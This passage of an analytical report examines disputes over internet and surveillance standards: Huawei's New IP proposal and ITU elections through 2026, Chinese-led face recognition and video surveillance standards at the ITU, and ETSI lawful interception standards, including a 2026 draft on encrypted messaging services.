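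| November 2020 | IETF side meeting | Future IP Evolution | New addressing and forwarding |
| March 2021 | ITU Study Group 13 | Polymorphic networking | Connecting unlike networks |
| March 2021 | ITU Study Group 13 | Immersive real-time communications | Guaranteed delivery |
| September 2021 | ITU Study Group 17 | Security guidelines for deterministic communication services | Guaranteed delivery |
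| July 2022 | ITU Study Group 13 | Decentralised trustworthy network infrastructure | Built-in authentication |

The DNS Research Federation describes this as a deliberate strategy, which it calls forum shopping. It argues that New IP's proponents split the proposal into smaller pieces, renamed them and took them to several bodies so that opponents would find them harder to recognise.

The evidence only partly fits that description. Huawei presented New IP at an informal side meeting of the IETF in November 2019, but the IETF stated in March 2020 that it had received no formal proposal. Huawei took its formal request to the ITU first, so it was not responding to a rejection by the IETF. That choice is consistent with a search for a friendlier committee, but also with wanting the top-down process that Huawei's contribution openly requested. When engineers later took addressing drafts to the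 IETF, they were doing what the IETF had asked.

It is also hard to say what counts as New IP. The DNS Research Federation treats "information-centric networking", which came up at Study Group 13 in July 2022, as New IP under another name. But the IETF's sister research organisation already had a group working on that subject, and both Sharp and the Internet Society cite the group as evidence that New IP was unnecessary. Engineers in many countries also work on guaranteed data delivery for factories. Counting every such project as New IP would make the term too broad. A sounder test is whether a proposal changes the addresses or forwarding rules for the whole internet or adds a service within one operator's network.

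### The charge of state control

Three features of New IP could have helped a government control its citizens' communications. Addresses that identified people or content would have let network operators use that information to decide what to carry. Authentication at every connection would have made anonymous use harder. According to Hogewoning, central authorities could also have ordered parts of the network to block a particular flow of data. The DNS Research Federation adds that in China and several developing countries the state owns or licenses the internet providers, so the government would end up with these powers. It could then cut off one person or one website instead of shutting down a whole network.

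According to the Internet Governance Project, ICANN's technical staff objected to Huawei's wish to set security policies based on a user's identity. They warned that linking identity to addresses could seriously damage privacy, and noted that Huawei had not explained how this would work.

Huawei told the Financial Times that it was responding to technical needs and had built no form of control into the design. On its website, it called New IP "a technology study initiative" about how the internet might serve industry and society. The blocking feature also had an ordinary security purpose. Huawei's tutorial listed denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker overwhelms a target with traffic, among the problems to solve, and a victim needs some way to have the network stop that traffic. But the same mechanism could also be used to block a dissident, and Huawei published no safeguards to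 limit who could use it.

The most detailed challenge to the charge comes from Mueller and Yoo (2023), two legal researchers at the University of Pennsylvania. In *Crouching Tiger, Hidden Agenda?*, they concluded that it was "far from clear" that China intended New IP as a "trojan horse for digital authoritarianism". Their main argument is that China did not need New IP because the government already controls the internet at home through licences, state-run connections to the outside world, rules that make companies liable for what users post, and real-name registration. They also doubted that the ITU could have imposed New IP on anyone, since its study groups work by consensus and companies adopt its standards voluntarily.

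Mueller and Yoo found it equally plausible that the motive was economic, because upgrading internet technology is central to China's industrial policy. Sharp's paper supports this reading. Huawei's tutorial described a transport method that closely followed the company's own Big Packet Protocol, rather than setting out neutral requirements for others to meet. An ITU standard based on that work would have favoured Huawei over rival equipment makers.

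The DNS Research Federation sees the same industrial plans as evidence of political direction. It describes New IP as a company project that ministries, state firms and universities later took over. The list of original sponsors contradicts that account, since the industry ministry signed the first contribution and both operators are state-controlled. But the signature does not establish the ministry's motive, because the ministry is also responsible for promoting Chinese technology companies.

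Mueller and Yoo's argument is strong for China but weaker for other countries. A government without China's controls might have welcomed equipment with identification and blocking built in, and it could have cited an ITU Recommendation to justify the purchase. The available evidence therefore supports a narrower charge than the one newspapers made. Huawei proposed features that would have made control easier and did little to prevent their misuse, but nobody has produced a document showing that it chose them for that purpose.

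### The elections of 2022 and 2026

Every four years the ITU's member states hold a plenipotentiary conference, which elects the organisation's leaders and decides what it should work on. The 2022 election for secretary-general, held in Bucharest seven months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, became a contest over the ITU's role in the internet. Russia nominated Rashid Ismailov, a former deputy communications minister who had also worked for Huawei. The United States nominated Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who ran the ITU's development bureau. She won by 139 votes to 25.

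Russia lost two further elections at the same conference. According to the official ITU results, it received 73 votes for the Council, which supervises the organisation between conferences, while the last successful candidate in its region received 134. Its candidate for the Radio Regulations Board, which interprets the rules on radio frequencies and satellite orbits, lost to a Kazakh candidate by 57 votes to 76.

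Other authoritarian states did well. China and Saudi Arabia each won seats on both bodies, China with 135 votes for the Council and 123 for the board. The United Arab Emirates received 164 votes for the Council, more than any other state in its region. V-Dem classed all three as autocracies. Many governments that refused to support Russia evidently voted for other non-democratic states, so the vote was mainly a judgement on Russia and its invasion, and is weak evidence of a general turn against government control of the internet.

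Russia tried to regain its seats at the next conference, in Doha in November 2026. A month before the vote, an association of Russian telecom companies asked President Putin to strengthen the campaign, complaining that the digital ministry had practically abandoned its international work. The ministry denied this and described large-scale preparations, according to *Связисты распереживались* (2026), from the Russian trade outlet ComNews. The result barely changed, and Russia won neither seat, receiving 72 votes for the Council and 58 for the board, according to EconoTimes' *Russia Fails to Win ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board Seats* (2026). Russia had always held these seats before 2022 and cannot try again until 2030, as ComNews' *Агония в Дохе* (2026) points out.

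Bogdan-Martin ran unopposed in Doha and won 164 of the 173 votes cast, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*. Her share was larger than in 2022, but because she had no rival, it cannot show how many governments prefer the American view of the ITU's role.

Alexander (2026), in *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*, welcomed the elections because they left democratic nations in control of the ITU's leadership. Candidates from the United States, Japan, France and Estonia won four of the five top posts, but the new deputy secretary-general comes from Bahrain, which both V-Dem and the Economist Intelligence Unit class as authoritarian. China again won seats on the Council and the board. Alexander, who as a US official managed the end of American oversight of ICANN, also thought open battles over internet governance were fading.

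Russia still has its vote in the ITU despite losing these posts, and Russian companies took part in the discussions about reopening the treaty.

### The treaty question in Doha

After the Bucharest conference, the ITU reconvened an expert group to review the International Telecommunication Regulations. The group was open to member states and sector members and held its last meeting in January 2026. Belarus, Tajikistan, the Russian operators Rostelecom and MegaFon, and a Russian policy centre submitted ideas on how to proceed with revising the treaty. The Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications (RCC), which brings together the communications authorities of Russia and other former Soviet states, also submitted ideas, according to RCC's *Final Meeting of ITU Expert Group on International Telecommunication Regulations* (2026). In March, the group's chair sent ITU's *Final Report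 by the Chair of EG-ITRs* (2026) to the Council.

On 7 November, two days before the Doha conference opened, a group of African countries proposed changes to Resolution 146, which governs how the ITU reviews the treaty. *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance*, a report on the internet industry news site CircleID, stressed that the proposal concerned the review and would not in itself change how the internet is managed. Some governments wanted to reopen treaty negotiations, while others wanted to end the review.

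The Internet Society, which attended as an observer, opposed a new treaty conference. It warned in its *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) that another conference could revive the split of 2012 and lead to treaty rules on matters that technical bodies already handle. It also opposed any attempt to centralise control over internet addresses and routing at the ITU, an idea familiar from the New IP dispute. Governments had submitted further proposals on domain name security, internet addresses and how networks pay each other for traffic. The number of such proposals counts against Alexander's view that the conflict is fading, though she was writing about open confrontation, and the plenipotentiary had a week left to run when her article appeared.

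The conference ended on 27 November. Of the ITU's 194 member states, 179 attended and 158 signed the Final Acts, the official record of what the conference adopted. The ITU's closing announcement covered network resilience, affordable access and standards for artificial intelligence. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that the announcement gave no details of what delegates had decided about the treaty or the other internet proposals.

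The answer should be in the provisional Final Acts, which the ITU posted the same day, but only authorised users can open them. In early December 2026 the public still could not check whether governments had continued the review, ended it or called another treaty conference. The 158 signatures do not show which option governments chose, because states sign the Final Acts as a whole and can attach reservations to parts they dislike. The ITU has published the Final Acts of earlier plenipotentiary conferences, so the restriction may be temporary.

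## Face recognition and video surveillance standards at the ITU

Engineers in an ITU study group were writing standards for surveillance cameras while governments argued over whether the ITU should write rules for the internet. Chinese telecom operators, equipment makers and universities supplied much of the text. In April 2021 the group abandoned a draft on face recognition after European governments objected, but the ITU approved several other surveillance standards from the same group of companies.

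### The leaked drafts

The work became widely known in December 2019, when the Financial Times' *Chinese tech groups shaping UN facial recognition standards* reported on leaked ITU documents. The companies proposing standards for face recognition, video monitoring, and the surveillance of cities and vehicles included the telecom equipment maker ZTE, the security camera maker Dahua, and the state-owned operator China Telecom. The newspaper described the proposals as an attempt to open new markets in developing countries.

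According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards*, the face recognition draft would have required systems to store in a database the facial features they detected, including race, skin colour, birthmarks and scars. The draft also suggested that employers could use the systems to confirm that staff had come to work, and that police could use them to examine people in public places. Police could also compare "the country's fugitive library with the local population library" to find wanted people hiding in the area.

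Dahua is the closest of the three companies to a security contractor, since its main business is surveillance equipment. Earlier in 2019 the United States had put it on a trade blacklist for its part in abuses against Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in China. The ITU, ZTE and Dahua did not immediately answer the South China Morning Post's questions.

### How the face recognition draft failed

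The draft was two years old when it leaked. According to ITU records, China Telecom proposed a standard on "requirements for face recognition systems" in September 2017. That November, the ITU registered the draft, *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance systems* (ITU, 2017). The titles differ slightly, but the draft probably grew out of the proposal. The draft's editors were Doudou Hu and Yuan Zhang. The ITU did not list their employers, but its summary of a later meeting gives Zhang's as China Telecom (ITU, 2026).

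According to the press reports, the proposers expected to finish by the end of 2019 and to use the ITU's fast approval route. In March 2020, however, the ITU moved the draft to the slower route for texts with policy or regulatory implications, where a single member state can block the final decision. According to an ITU report on the work of Study Group 16, the committee responsible, the group had never taken a Recommendation through that route, and the first to complete it was a later text on distributed ledgers.

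The change came three months after the leak, but the ITU gave no reason for it. The slower route is not used only for disputes over human rights. Another ITU draft led by Dahua, on sensor networks for fighting forest fires, took the same route in 2021, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *Dahua leads work to shape smart IoT standards for fighting forest fires* (2021).

Governments then began to intervene. For the study group's June 2020 meeting, Canada and the United States jointly submitted a "proposed way forward", which the ITU lists under the draft's working code, *F.FRAVSReqs* (2020). The ITU also lists proposals and comments from Britain. In its summary of the meeting, ITU (2020) reported that the surveillance experts had debated several options without reaching consensus.

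In April 2021 Britain asked the group to delete the draft. Nineteen European states and the European Union asked it to stop the work, and the group agreed. The group's chair, Noah Luo of Huawei, described the draft as "controversial" in a report to the body that oversees the ITU's standards work (ITU, 2021).

With twenty states openly opposed, the draft would have failed on either route, because two objecting states can stop a text at a meeting even on the fast route. The slower route did, however, remove the risk that the draft would pass because too few governments had read the announcement and objected in time.

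The reasons for the European objection are not public because the ITU restricts its text, along with the British and North American papers, to members. The order of events suggests that publicity helped to defeat the draft, but without these documents outsiders cannot tell how much the governments' case rested on human rights, commercial interests or the quality of the draft.

### What the ITU approved

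The same governments did not stop the rest of the surveillance work. At the April 2021 meeting, the study group sent three other surveillance texts for fast-track approval and began work on four new ones. It had also advanced three such texts at the 2020 meeting that deadlocked over face recognition.

Chinese organisations supplied most of the material. The ITU (2021) list for the April meeting contains 105 contributions, and twelve of the last fifty were for the surveillance experts. Chinese companies, universities and research institutes submitted ten of those twelve, one of them jointly with China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The other two were the British and European requests to end the face recognition work.

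Despite their numbers, the Chinese participants did not get everything they wanted. China Telecom, Huawei and several research institutes also proposed a regional branch of the study group for East and Southeast Asia, but the meeting did not support it.

Four of the Recommendations that the ITU did approve show how the work developed:

| Recommendation | Subject | Proposers or listed supporters | First recorded step | Approved or published |
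|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.626.5 | Architecture of an "intelligent" surveillance system | China Telecom, Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications | January 2015 | May 2019, revised March 2022 |
| H.627.3 | Protocols linking the parts of such a system | Dahua, Huawei, China Telecom, Beijing Zhongdun Security Technology Development | March 2021 | December 2022 |
| F.743.19 | Analysis functions and grades for cameras | China Mobile, China Telecom, Huawei | April 2021 | December 2022 |
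| F.743.22 | Systems for training surveillance algorithms | Dahua | March 2021 | December 2022 |

These texts build on the general design in ITU's *Architectural requirements for a video surveillance system* (2019), which divides a surveillance network into functional units. The "premises unit" contains the camera, the "media storage unit" keeps the recordings, and the "customer unit" serves the person watching. Other units distribute the video and manage the system.

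H.626.5 describes an architecture for video surveillance systems that also analyse the images they capture. Its first text was ITU's *H.IVSArch-Functional architecture of intelligent visual surveillance* (2015), and the first edition followed more than four years later. The edition now in force is ITU's *Architecture for intelligent video surveillance systems* (2022).

The ITU's H.627.3, *Protocols for intelligent video surveillance systems* (2022), specifies the interfaces and the sequence of messages between the units. An earlier ITU summary listed what the protocols would carry: short video clips, still images, files and "structured description data", meaning fields that a computer can search. The summary does not list the fields, so it does not show whether they include race or skin colour. The editors were Weisheng Kong, BingYang Wang and Chaoming Zhuang. The ITU names the four organisations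 that supported the project but does not match the editors to them. Approval took 21 months on the fast route, and the ITU's entry records no objection.

According to its summary (ITU, 2022), F.743.19 covers functions that the camera itself may perform: checking the quality of its own video, detecting tampering, improving the picture, finding a target and extracting its features, and identifying how an object behaves. It also sets requirements for grading cameras on these functions. The ITU received the proposal for the Recommendation in April 2021, at the meeting that ended the face recognition work.

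The same month, the ITU posted a Dahua proposal on training algorithms that closely matches the title of Recommendation F.743.22, which the ITU issued as *Requirements and architecture of an algorithm-training system for intelligent video surveillance* (2022). The 22-page Recommendation covers the design of a training system and the steps for using it.

The European veto therefore stopped the ITU only from endorsing face recognition by name, with the uses and data fields in the leaked draft. The ITU could still standardise cameras that extract features from the people or things they film, and networks that carry the results. A manufacturer could use both in a face recognition system.

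The vehicle surveillance work described in the leak made less progress. Hu and Zhang also edited ITU's *Requirements for vehicle recognition application in intelligent video surveillance systems* (2018). The draft stayed on the fast route but was still unfinished after six years, and in 2024 the ITU carried it over to its next four-year programme.

### From specification to purchase

A functional specification can favour a seller without naming it. The companies that proposed Recommendation F.743.19 could choose functions that their cameras already had. A city with few engineers can copy that list of functions into a tender for cameras, or ask for a certain grade. A rival whose cameras do something else well, or leave the analysis to a separate computer, then has to redesign its product or persuade the city to change the tender.

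A city that builds its control room around the H.627.3 protocol will want later cameras to use it too, which helps the companies that already sell compatible cameras. But because the protocol is published, other manufacturers can also connect their equipment. The city would depend more on a supplier if it used that supplier's private protocol.

Product testing could strengthen both effects. One of the texts that went forward in April 2021, a test specification for video surveillance networks, was meant to support a pilot scheme for checking whether products conform to ITU standards. Officials could easily require a certificate from such a scheme.

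Some evidence suggests that companies wrote standards around their own products. A source who worked closely with the ITU told the Financial Times that ZTE's Smart Street 2.0 closely resembled a proposed standard for smart street lights, according to Biometric Update's *Standards for biometric surveillance being drafted for ITU by Chinese businesses*. This is one anonymous account of one product, though companies usually join standards committees to shape standards in favor of their own products.

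There is little evidence that governments then turned these standards into purchasing rules. Experts told the Financial Times that developing countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia commonly adopt ITU standards as policy. Richard Wingfield of Global Partners Digital, a company that works on human rights online, said African states tended to follow China and the ITU because they lacked the resources to write their own standards. Tom Duesterberg of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, said in Axios' *China's move on face-recognition standards* that China offers equipment and funding on condition that countries use its standards. Neither named a law, loan agreement or tender that cites an ITU surveillance Recommendation.

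Uganda bought a Huawei camera system with face recognition, but that purchase alone does not show that an ITU standard influenced the choice. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, another American think tank, counted 63 countries that Chinese companies were supplying with AI surveillance technology by September 2019. That was more than three years before the ITU approved H.627.3 and F.743.19, so the companies had already built a large export business without them. The new standards might help the companies keep those customers or win new contracts. Researchers could test this by searching camera tenders for the standards' numbers.

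Buyers also have other standards to choose from. Camera makers have used specifications from the Open Network Video Interface Forum, an industry group founded in 2008, and an IEC committee also writes video surveillance standards. *Intelligent visual systems and services*, the ITU's mandate for the surveillance experts, acknowledges both. It also states a commercial motive, citing a forecast that the market would grow from $36.9 billion in 2018 to $68.3 billion in 2023 and calling for a wider range of standards to match.

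### The human rights criticism and the replies

Mehwish Ansari of Article 19, which defends freedom of expression, told the Financial Times that ITU standards meetings had "virtually no human rights, consumer protection, or data protection experts present". She also thought the technology was not mature enough to standardise. Other human rights lawyers objected that the proposals went beyond technical specifications and recommended policy.

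The suggested police uses illustrate that objection. To compare a list of fugitives with a "local population library", a government must first hold facial data on everyone who lives in the area. Legislatures or courts normally decide whether it should, but the draft presents the comparison as an ordinary application, alongside checking staff attendance.

Axios expected China would probably present ITU approval as a United Nations endorsement of how it used its products. Humanitarian groups worried that standards would increase the companies' export income, which would pay for more research into technology used for repression at home.

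The main reply is that such standards exist to make equipment work together, and that a standards committee is therefore a poor place to settle a humanitarian dispute. On 29 November 2019, just before the leak, the ITU approved a revision of its basic text on the subject, *Requirements and service description for video surveillance* (ITU, 2019). Its summary gives the aim as interoperability between the systems of different telecom operators and the equipment of different vendors. Axios, which also reported the criticism, pointed out that face recognition can help find missing people and that products from different companies need common file formats to share data.

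That defence works for H.627.3, which covers the exchange of messages. It works less well for F.743.19, because a grade for detecting behaviour describes what a camera can do, whether or not it connects to another company's equipment. It is weakest for the abandoned draft's database of race and skin colour, because two systems can exchange a photograph and an identity number without either field. If some buyers wanted those fields, the draft could have defined a common format for them and left its use optional.

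The ITU's defenders can also argue that its committees are open to any member with a better proposal. This is largely true for governments, as the European states showed when they ended the face recognition work, but less true for rights groups, which must pay a fee and get their own government's approval to join. A group that investigates police surveillance in an authoritarian state would need the consent of the government it criticises. Only governments and the European Union formally asked for the draft to end in April 2021.

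### Ethnicity in China's domestic standards

China's own surveillance standards give the critics a stronger case than the ITU's published texts do. IPVM, a video surveillance research company, found that Chinese firms had helped the authorities write specifications for tracking ethnicity, according to Context's *China found using surveillance firms to help write ethnic-tracking specs*. One face recognition standard, approved in November 2020, sorts skin colour into "white, black, yellow, brown, other", according to Biometric Update. IPVM named the face recognition company Yitu as a co-author. Beijing, Shanghai and several provinces adopted surveillance standards of this kind.

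Dahua denied involvement in creating the standard. It had also denied selling an "ethnicity-focused recognition function" before IPVM and the Los Angeles Times reported that Dahua's systems had sent "real-time Uyghur Warnings" to Chinese police, a finding described in Biometric Update's *Investigation reveals Dahua biometric systems sent ethnicity warnings to Chinese police*. The Chinese government denies abusing anyone's rights in Xinjiang, where most Uyghurs live.

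Caitlin Bishop of the campaign group Privacy International told Context that police in New York, Italy and New Zealand had also sought technology to filter faces by race or ethnicity, but she considered the scale and centralisation of the Chinese system unmatched.

The domestic standards make it less likely that the race field in the leaked ITU draft was a careless entry in a long list, because Chinese police had a use for that information and Dahua reportedly supplied it. But they do not show that China was exporting a finished national standard through the ITU. The draft leaked almost a year before China approved the skin colour standard, so it cannot have been a copy of that text. Companies in the same industry may have written similar requirements for both the ITU and the Chinese standards.

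### The work in 2026

Study Group 21 has taken over the surveillance work from Study Group 16, and Luo of Huawei is still the chair. The group's July 2026 meeting drew 509 participants from 35 countries (ITU, 2026). Zhang, who edited the abandoned face recognition draft, leads the surveillance experts. She also co-chairs the larger working party they report to, with an engineer from Nokia.

ITU's *Intelligent visual systems and services* sets out the experts' current mandate, which still describes video surveillance as a typical application. The mandate includes security, privacy and the "grading and ranking" of video analysis. The experts are also responsible for maintaining the earlier surveillance Recommendations.

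But most of their new work concerns machines and buildings. In July the study group sent four of their texts for fast-track approval. Three cover the inspection of solar farms, electrical substations and underground cable channels, and the fourth covers digital models of video surveillance systems. The group dropped a draft on point-to-point surveillance protocols that it had begun in 2020.

The ITU has not explained the change of emphasis. It may reflect caution after the face recognition dispute, or a change in who attends. The experts started six projects at their May 2026 meeting. Two have editors from State Grid, China's state-owned electricity company, according to the ITU summary of the meeting. Zhang is an editor of all six.

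## Police interception standards at ETSI

European governments ended the face recognition draft at the ITU, but they also help write surveillance standards. At ETSI, police forces, ministries and telecom companies agree on how a network operator should copy a suspect's calls and messages and deliver them to the authorities. Nokia Siemens Networks cited these standards when it defended a sale of monitoring equipment to Iran. In August 2026 the German news site netzpolitik.org published an ETSI draft on intercepting encrypted messages.

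### The committee and its members

On 17 January 1995 the Council of the European Union adopted a resolution on what police and security services needed from telecom operators. It did not appear in the EU's Official Journal until November 1996. The agencies wanted access to a target's communications in real time and, if an operator encrypted its traffic, a copy without the encryption. ETSI's *Terms of Reference for Technical Committee (TC) Lawful Interception (LI)* (2024) list support for this resolution first among the committee's activities. The committee also writes standards for "lawful disclosure", in which a company hands over stored data such as old call records.

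ETSI's flyer *TC LI Lawful Interception* lists four groups of members: law enforcement agencies, governments and regulators, communication service providers, and equipment vendors. Civil rights groups are not on the list, although ETSI's rules allow associations to join. The scope of ETSI's *Lawful Interception (LI); Requirements of Law Enforcement Agencies* (2017) includes state security agencies as well as the police.

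ETSI's *Meeting Report, Grimstad 3-5 April 2001* (2001) lists the 33 people who attended an early meeting, held when a working group still handled interception. Thirteen worked for makers of network equipment such as Ericsson, Nokia and Siemens, and at least six were British, German or Dutch officials. The chair came from the operator BT, and a Home Office official took the minutes. The minutes carry a notice against making them public, but the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, hosts a copy on a website.

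The list also includes specialist security contractors, among them Comverse Infosys and Aqsacom, which sold interception systems. Comverse presented suggested requirements for intercepting e-mail, drawn up after talking to its customers. The chair proposed making this a separate project later. ETSI now has a standard for intercepting messaging services, but the minutes do not show whether Comverse's paper influenced it. Two delegates came from ZNIIS, a telecom research institute in Moscow, but the minutes record no contribution from either.

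3GPP has a sister group that builds interception into mobile networks. The 3GPP (2008) minutes record seventeen participants at its April 2008 meeting in Vancouver, including an employee of Germany's domestic intelligence service. An employee of Nokia Siemens Networks chaired the meeting. ZTE suggested ways to hand over intercepted internet calls and won some agreement, but the chair thought it was too early to decide. The code of conduct for these meetings barred delegates from attempting to "invade other delegate's computers".

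Both attendance lists are old, so they don't show which contractors take part now. The committee still meets the industry at ISS World, a trade fair for surveillance technology. ETSI's *Technical Committee (TC) Lawful Interception (LI) Activity Report 2023* records that the committee's chair, from the operator Telefónica, spoke at the Prague fair, which always includes a session on ETSI's work.

### From the order to the agency

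An interception under ETSI's standards normally runs as follows:

1. The agency obtains authorisation under national law and sends the operator an order. It identifies the target, for example by a phone number, and sets a time limit. An ETSI standard gives this exchange a common electronic form.
2. The operator checks the order and enters it in an administration system, which instructs the relevant network equipment to look for that target.
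3. The equipment copies the target's communications as they pass through the network. It also produces metadata, such as who called whom, when and from where.
4. A mediation system at the operator converts the content and the metadata into ETSI's format, labels both with a reference to the order, and sends them to the agency over separate channels. If the order covers only metadata, the operator sends no content.
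5. The operator stops the interception when the order expires.

The common format saves money for everyone involved, because an agency can use one monitoring system for all operators and a manufacturer can sell the same product in many countries. It also helps specialist contractors, whose monitoring systems can receive data from any maker's network. ETSI has to revise the format often as services change. The main specification for delivery over internet connections went from version 3.30.1 in 2023 to version 3.38.1 in August 2026. The later version appears in *ETSI august 2026* (2026), a list from Moldova's standards institute (standard.md).

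Under Russia's system, known as SORM, operators must install equipment that connects their networks directly to the security service, the FSB, whose officers can start an interception themselves. Russian law requires a court order, but the officers do not have to show it to the operator, so the operator cannot check that the interception is authorised.

The European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015) that these arrangements violated the right to private life. The court considered it an important safeguard to show the operator the order. It also objected to a Russian rule against logging interceptions, because without logs a supervisor could not discover taps made without court approval.

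Under ETSI's model, the operator keeps its own record of each interception, which an auditor can compare with the agency's. But this protection depends on national law. An operator cannot refuse a valid order on the grounds that the law is unjust, and a government could use ETSI's delivery format while also giving its agencies direct access. Some countries besides Russia have allowed this. Vodafone reported in 2014 that agencies in a small number of the countries where it operated had direct access to its network.

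### Use outside Europe and the sale to Iran

ETSI says in its terms of reference that most countries outside the EU also require operators to support interception and "in general, follow the ETSI standards or a derivative of them". ETSI does not list these countries, and it has an interest in reporting wide use. Its committee page, *TC LI*, attributes worldwide adoption to greater efficiency and lower cost.

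Suppliers sell interception systems widely. Utimaco, a German company, advertised more than 150 installations in 60 countries as a sponsor of ISS World in 2011. The advertisement does not show how many of those installations used ETSI's format.

In the best-known sale, Nokia Siemens Networks, a Finnish-German joint venture, supplied interception technology to Iran's main telecom company in 2008. The Wall Street Journal reported the sale in June 2009, while the Iranian authorities were suppressing protests over the presidential election, and linked the company's monitoring centre to the inspection of internet traffic. Nokia Siemens Networks replied that its equipment could monitor only local phone calls, and denied supplying any technology for inspecting or filtering the internet. It added that most countries, including EU members and the United States, require lawful interception, and that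 ETSI and 3GPP set the standards for it.

That defence is stronger for the network than for the monitoring centre. Few operators could legally run a mobile network without an interception function, but a manufacturer can sell the network without a monitoring centre, the separate system an agency uses to receive and analyse intercepted calls. An executive of the company drew this distinction before the European Parliament in 2010 and said the company should have understood the situation in Iran better. The company had sold its monitoring-centre business in 2009.

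The company had also helped write the standards it cited, since one of its employees was chairing the 3GPP interception group in the year of the sale. The minutes of the April 2008 meeting do not mention Iran or contain any sign that the company shaped the specifications for that customer. Iran could probably have bought similar equipment elsewhere. If ETSI's own argument about cost is right, common standards made such purchases cheaper.

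Meeting the standard showed only that the equipment could deliver data in the right form. "Lawful" here means lawful in the country where the agency operates, and Iranian law did not protect the government's opponents. ETSI leaves such judgements to legislators, who can use export controls to decide which states may buy interception equipment.

### The draft on encrypted services

Phone companies can usually listen to the calls they carry. But services such as WhatsApp and Signal use end-to-end encryption, so the sender's phone encrypts each message and only the recipient's phone can decrypt it. The provider therefore has no readable copy to give the police.

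Standards engineers have long worked on encryption. At the Vancouver meeting in 2008, BT announced that it would propose an ETSI project on encrypted content and the handover of keys. A more recent idea was a "trusted authenticated entity" that would receive and manage an access key. heise online's *Crypto Wars* reported that ETSI had considered this idea as part of an EU expert group on police access to data. Another heise online article attributed it to ETSI's cybersecurity committee, so it is not evidence of what the interception committee prefers.

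The draft that netzpolitik.org published is ETSI's *Lawful Interception (LI); Study on LI for Encrypted Electronic Communications Services (ECS)* (2026), numbered TR 104 195 and dated 9 January. It covers services with and without phone numbers, including messaging apps. It concerns a provider that supplies the encryption and is legally required to help an agency read a target's messages as the participants see them. The provider would not necessarily have to be able to read the messages itself.

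TR 104 195 is a technical report for discussion, and would not oblige any company to build anything. Its scope promises the arguments for and against each approach from all participants. In January the chapters for the main problems, the possible solutions and the assessment were still empty. The completed part is a list of requirements, with these main safeguards:

| Risk | Requirement in the draft |
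|---|---|
| Mass surveillance | The operator intercepts one approved target at a time, and nobody can use the system for indiscriminate monitoring |
| Misuse by staff | No employee can gain unauthorised access alone; the provider logs every attempt, and someone independent monitors the logs |
| Misuse by an agency | Where the law requires it, cleared auditors compare the provider's records with the agency's |
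| Intruders | The interception system is at least as secure as the service itself |
| Weaker encryption | Interception uses cryptography no weaker than the service's own |
| Secret methods | The provider's protocols should be public unless this conflicts with another requirement |

Some of these requirements are hard to reconcile with the rest of the list. Every user must be open to interception, and the target must not be able to detect it. The provider would have to build the capability into the service for everyone, so only its use would be narrow. Audits apply "where required by legislation", so a government that requires none could still buy compliant equipment.

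Under the draft's encryption requirement, a protocol's formal security proof, for example, should still hold during interception. For an end-to-end encrypted service, such a proof is usually meant to show that only the participants can read a message, which cannot remain true if a police agency receives a readable copy. The proof could still hold only if it treated the agency as another permitted reader, which would change what users are promised.

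The draft recommends leaving out any mandatory requirement that no practical solution can meet. This is sensible for an ordinary standard, but here it could mean dropping a safeguard that engineers cannot reconcile with access. Until ETSI fills in the chapter on solutions, nobody can tell which requirements would be left out.

The study's status since January is unclear. The latest public evidence is the Swedish Delegation's *Non-paper on Lawful Access to Data for Law Enforcement* (2026), dated 14 April and circulated to EU governments in June. Sweden reported there that ETSI and 3GPP were "actively working to assess possible technical solutions", but did not name TR 104 195 or give a completion date.

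3GPP has made more progress on mobile networks. ETSI's *5G; Lawful Interception Handling of Protected Services* (2026), published in July, examines services for which the operator supplies the encryption keys. One proposed solution is a dedicated decryption function in the network, and another would let interception begin partway through an encrypted conversation. The study does not cover independent apps whose keys the operator does not manage. 3GPP has also started a *Study on Lawful Interception for 6G* (2026).

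### Targeted access and the risk of intruders

Sweden supports "lawful access by design", which would oblige companies to build services so that agencies can read messages with judicial approval. It wants access to remain targeted and subject to independent oversight. It also calls strong end-to-end encryption a cornerstone of cybersecurity and insists that access must not weaken it, but the paper does not explain how a provider could meet both requirements.

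A standard could still be better than some of the alternatives. According to heise online, Belgian police consider spyware on suspects' phones uncertain, expensive and sometimes ineffective. Spyware also depends on security flaws that the manufacturer has not fixed, which criminals can use too. Outsiders can at least examine a published interface, unlike a secret weakness in the cryptography.

The 3GPP study adds a practical argument. It reports that operators have mostly left encryption off where it might obstruct interception, which exposes the traffic to any third party and usually also disables protection against tampering. A workable standard could therefore improve security on services that now have no such encryption. This argument does not apply to Signal or WhatsApp, which already encrypt every message.

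Police also have other ways to read messages from those apps. *Immer mehr Polizei überwacht Messenger wie WhatsApp* (Meister, 2026) reports, based on a customs investigation document, that German authorities regularly monitor WhatsApp, Telegram and Signal without spyware. A professor of criminal law considers this monitoring unlawful. The practice weakens the claim that encryption leaves investigators without access to messages, but it also supports the view that the law should set clear rules for access.

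The main argument against a standard is that people other than the police can use the access it creates. CERT.at's *Lawful access to encrypted data* (2026), an essay from Austria's computer emergency response team, compares the idea to a bulletproof vest that must let a police officer's bullet through if there is a warrant. The essay says the systems that broker access would become a "huge jackpot" for attackers, so CERT.at rejects any master key and wants an audit trail that nobody can manipulate. The ETSI draft cites academic work on a similar goal, preventing an agency from using its access without leaving a verifiable record.

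In 2004 and 2005, intruders switched on a dormant interception function in Vodafone Greece's Ericsson exchanges and tapped about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. Vodafone had not installed the management software that normally controls and records such taps. An audit requirement might have exposed the intruders sooner, but leaving the function out of the exchanges would have prevented this misuse.

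The breaches of American carriers disclosed in 2024 affected far more people. The Wall Street Journal reported in October that hackers linked to China might have had access for months to systems the carriers used for court-ordered wiretaps. The following month, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that the intruders had stolen customers' call records and copied information that law enforcement had requested under court orders. The intruders had also obtained the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. China denied responsibility. A list of wiretap targets could show a foreign intelligence service which of its agents the FBI had identified.

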